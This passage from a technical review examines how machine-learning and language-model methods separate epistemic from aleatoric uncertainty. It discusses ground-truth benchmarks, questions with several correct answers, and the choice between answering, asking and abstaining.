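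The label-noise experiment also has a weakness. Noise makes each label less informative, so even a perfect epistemic estimate should rise somewhat with the noise when the amount of data is fixed. Suppose a learner must find out which of two equally likely labels is correct for a group of images. One label that is always right removes all the uncertainty, but one that is wrong 30% of the time leaves 0.88 bits. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses a similar experiment with up to half the labels randomised. Its score is 0 when the noise does not affect the epistemic estimate and 1 for full entanglement. It allows for a little leakage by treating only scores above 0.3 as substantial contamination.

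### Artificial outcomes with a known answer

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark, which uses data created so that the researchers can calculate epistemic uncertainty instead of relying on substitutes for it. They object that success at novelty detection doesn't show that an epistemic estimate is correct, and that even a perfect estimate might detect novelty badly. Mucsányi is the paper's last author, so the new benchmark is partly a revision of the 2024 one.

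Wizgall and colleagues took the inputs from 13 real tables of data and generated the outcomes artificially. Since they chose the process that produced the outcomes, they could work out which functions were still plausible after a given training sample. They define total uncertainty as the deployed model's expected loss over those plausible functions. For squared error, the epistemic part is:

variance of the plausible true averages + (mean of those averages − model's prediction)²

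Suppose the training data leave two equally plausible distances to a wall, 10 and 14 metres, and every member of an ensemble predicts 13. The plausible distances have a mean of 12 and a variance of 4, and the prediction is 1 metre from that mean, so the epistemic uncertainty is 4 + 1² = 5. The ensemble's estimate of this uncertainty is 0 because its members agree.

This definition includes the model's own mistake. It also avoids the opposite error of comparing the model with the single true function. If the wall is 14 metres away and a model predicts 14, that comparison gives zero epistemic uncertainty, even though the information available to the model could not confirm the prediction. Under Wizgall and colleagues' definition, the model's epistemic uncertainty is 4 + 2² = 8.

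Of the 17 methods tested, two that use Gaussian processes, *spectral-normalised neural Gaussian processes* and *variational latent Gaussian processes*, came closest to the true values. Most methods tracked the variance of the plausible functions better than the full quantity, because they did not capture the model's bias. This supports the argument that standard estimates leave out mistakes that all members share.

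The result may not carry over to images, because the benchmark tests predictions of quantities from tables. One of its three ways of generating outcomes is also a Gaussian process, which could favour methods of the same family. The other two are decision trees and neural networks, so any such advantage applies to only part of the benchmark.

The older entropy split is still used despite these findings. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty-aware machine learning, applies it to the ten-member ensembles in its benchmark.

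### Questions with several correct answers

The same problem arises in everyday use of language models, whose answers can vary either because the model doesn't know or because the question has several correct answers. A model that spreads its answers over several hormones when asked which one is lacking in type 1 diabetes doesn't know, since the only correct answer is insulin. But a model that varies its answers when asked for a medication for type 2 diabetes may know the subject well, because several medications are correct.

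These examples come from *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025), which notes that researchers had tested uncertainty methods for language models almost entirely on questions with one correct answer. On such questions, total uncertainty is a good indicator of missing knowledge. If a model spreads its probability over many answers, it can't have put much on the correct one. If it puts most of its probability on one answer, that answer is probably correct, provided the model is usually right when it is confident.

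Both inferences fail when several answers are correct. Tomov and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of answers to the model's distribution. They prove that, for any forecast, this divergence is zero under one possible true distribution and at least the logarithm of the number of possible answers under another. Epistemic uncertainty therefore can't be determined from the forecast alone. In the example of the two coins, the divergence of a 50% forecast is zero for the fair coin and one bit for the trick coin.

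To test this, they used Wikipedia to estimate how the correct answers should be distributed. For the question "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they counted 188 passages that supported Elsa and 91 that supported Anna, which gives probabilities of 67% and 33%. They did this for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from the AmbigQA dataset. Counts from a second collection of text gave similar probabilities. The researchers focused on ambiguity that no follow-up question can resolve, unlike the missing country in the question about the Harry Potter film.

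The *Frozen* question shows how entropy can put two models in the wrong order:

| Model's answers | Entropy | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Elsa 67%, Anna 33% | 0.91 bits | 0 bits |
| Elsa 99%, Anna 1% | 0.08 bits | 1.29 bits |

Tomov and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5), each with and without training to follow instructions. They scored each method by how often it gave the higher estimate to the question with the higher epistemic uncertainty, so guessing scores 0.5. The ranges below cover all six versions, with TriviaQA supplying the questions that have one correct answer:

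| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Resistance to misleading prompts | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Disagreement among the three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small network reading the model's internal state | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Disagreement among the models was the most consistent method on TriviaQA but no better than guessing on MAQA. All the methods did worse as the questions became more ambiguous. On the most ambiguous questions, several methods gave lower estimates when epistemic uncertainty was higher.

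In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues proposed a method based on misleading prompts to solve this problem for questions with several valid answers. It treats a model as knowledgeable if misleading information in the prompt doesn't change its answers. Tomov and colleagues object that the method relies on unrealistic assumptions about how language models behave, and it did no better than semantic entropy in their test. They see more promise in building uncertainty into training, as in the 2024 work by Johnson and colleagues and by Ahdritz and colleagues on predicting several answers together.

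#### What the scores measure

The proof that a single forecast can't reveal whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric is sound, but the experimental scores depend on a debatable definition of knowledge. A model that answers "Elsa" every time is always right, yet by this definition its epistemic uncertainty is very high because it doesn't match how often Wikipedia mentions Anna. Similarly, how often Wikipedia mentions a drug is not a reason to prescribe it. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would match these frequencies even with unlimited data. The low scores therefore show only that the methods fail to predict a model's distance from Wikipedia's frequencies, and the methods might still predict wrong answers.

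Tomov and colleagues' argument against ensembles has a similar weakness. They imagine an ensemble in which each member gives all its probability to a different answer, while all the answers are equally likely to be correct. The ensemble's mutual information is at its maximum, but its average forecast matches the true probabilities, so they count its epistemic uncertainty as zero. Wizgall and colleagues would object that the average was right only by luck, because nothing in the training had shown that it would match the truth. A warning would have been reasonable in that case, even though Tomov and colleagues' test counts it as an error.

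The models are also small and, by late 2026, old, so the scores may not describe the best current systems. But the proof applies to models of any size, since even a better model forecasts 50% for a fair coin. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) evaluates how different sources of uncertainty affect the methods, and *ProbabilityBench* (2026) compares models against exact probabilities instead of estimates from text.

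### Answering, asking or abstaining

A system that can only answer or abstain doesn't need to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty for familiar kinds of image. Mucsányi and colleagues let each method abstain on its most uncertain images and averaged its accuracy on the rest over all abstention rates. On ImageNet, every method except Mahalanobis scored above 0.91, and only a few beat the ordinary softmax network. Evidential networks were better at predicting which of their answers were wrong, but they also made more mistakes, so they were not more accurate overall when allowed to abstain.

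Total uncertainty also remained useful on corrupted ImageNet images. At the highest corruption strength, accuracy fell below 25%, but most methods could still distinguish right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before. On CIFAR-10, this ability declined along with accuracy. A developer should therefore test abstention on the kinds of damaged input the system will receive, rather than assume good results on clean images will hold.

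When the system can also ask for help, it has to identify what kind would work. In De Jong and colleagues' example, a human may recognise an object that is clearly visible but unfamiliar to the system, but if the object is hidden from view, the system should take another picture. Based on their tests, the deep ensemble's epistemic estimate might be good enough for deciding when to ask a human. Its aleatoric estimate is less reliable for deciding when to take another picture, because it also depends on how much training data the system had.

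A chatbot has similar choices. In each case below, it splits its probability evenly between two answers, so its entropy is one bit:

| Reason for the split | Chance that one answer is right | Most useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers are correct | 1 | Give either or both |
| The user left out a detail that decides between them | 0.5 | Ask the user |
| The model doesn't know which is correct | 0.5 | Look it up, or abstain |

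A chatbot that abstains whenever its entropy is high will refuse a question that it can't get wrong. If it asks the user for more information instead, it will ask for an irrelevant detail in the first case and for a fact the user probably wanted to learn in the third. Measuring disagreement between models instead of entropy doesn't solve this, since different models may favour different correct answers.

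One possible remedy is to split the question into several that each have one correct answer. After producing "Elsa" and "Anna", the chatbot could check separately whether each is a princess in *Frozen*. If it is confident that both are, it can answer despite the high entropy of its original forecast. If it is unsure about both, it should look for more information. Tomov and colleagues didn't test this, but their results on TriviaQA suggest that entropy would be more informative for the separate questions. The chatbot would still need another way to detect a missing detail, such as checking whether its answer changes when it assumes a different country.

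If developers set a chatbot's threshold for abstaining using only questions with one correct answer, the threshold may look safe but make the chatbot refuse many harmless questions that have several. They could detect this by adding questions with several correct answers to the test and counting how often the chatbot refuses when every answer it was likely to give would have been correct.
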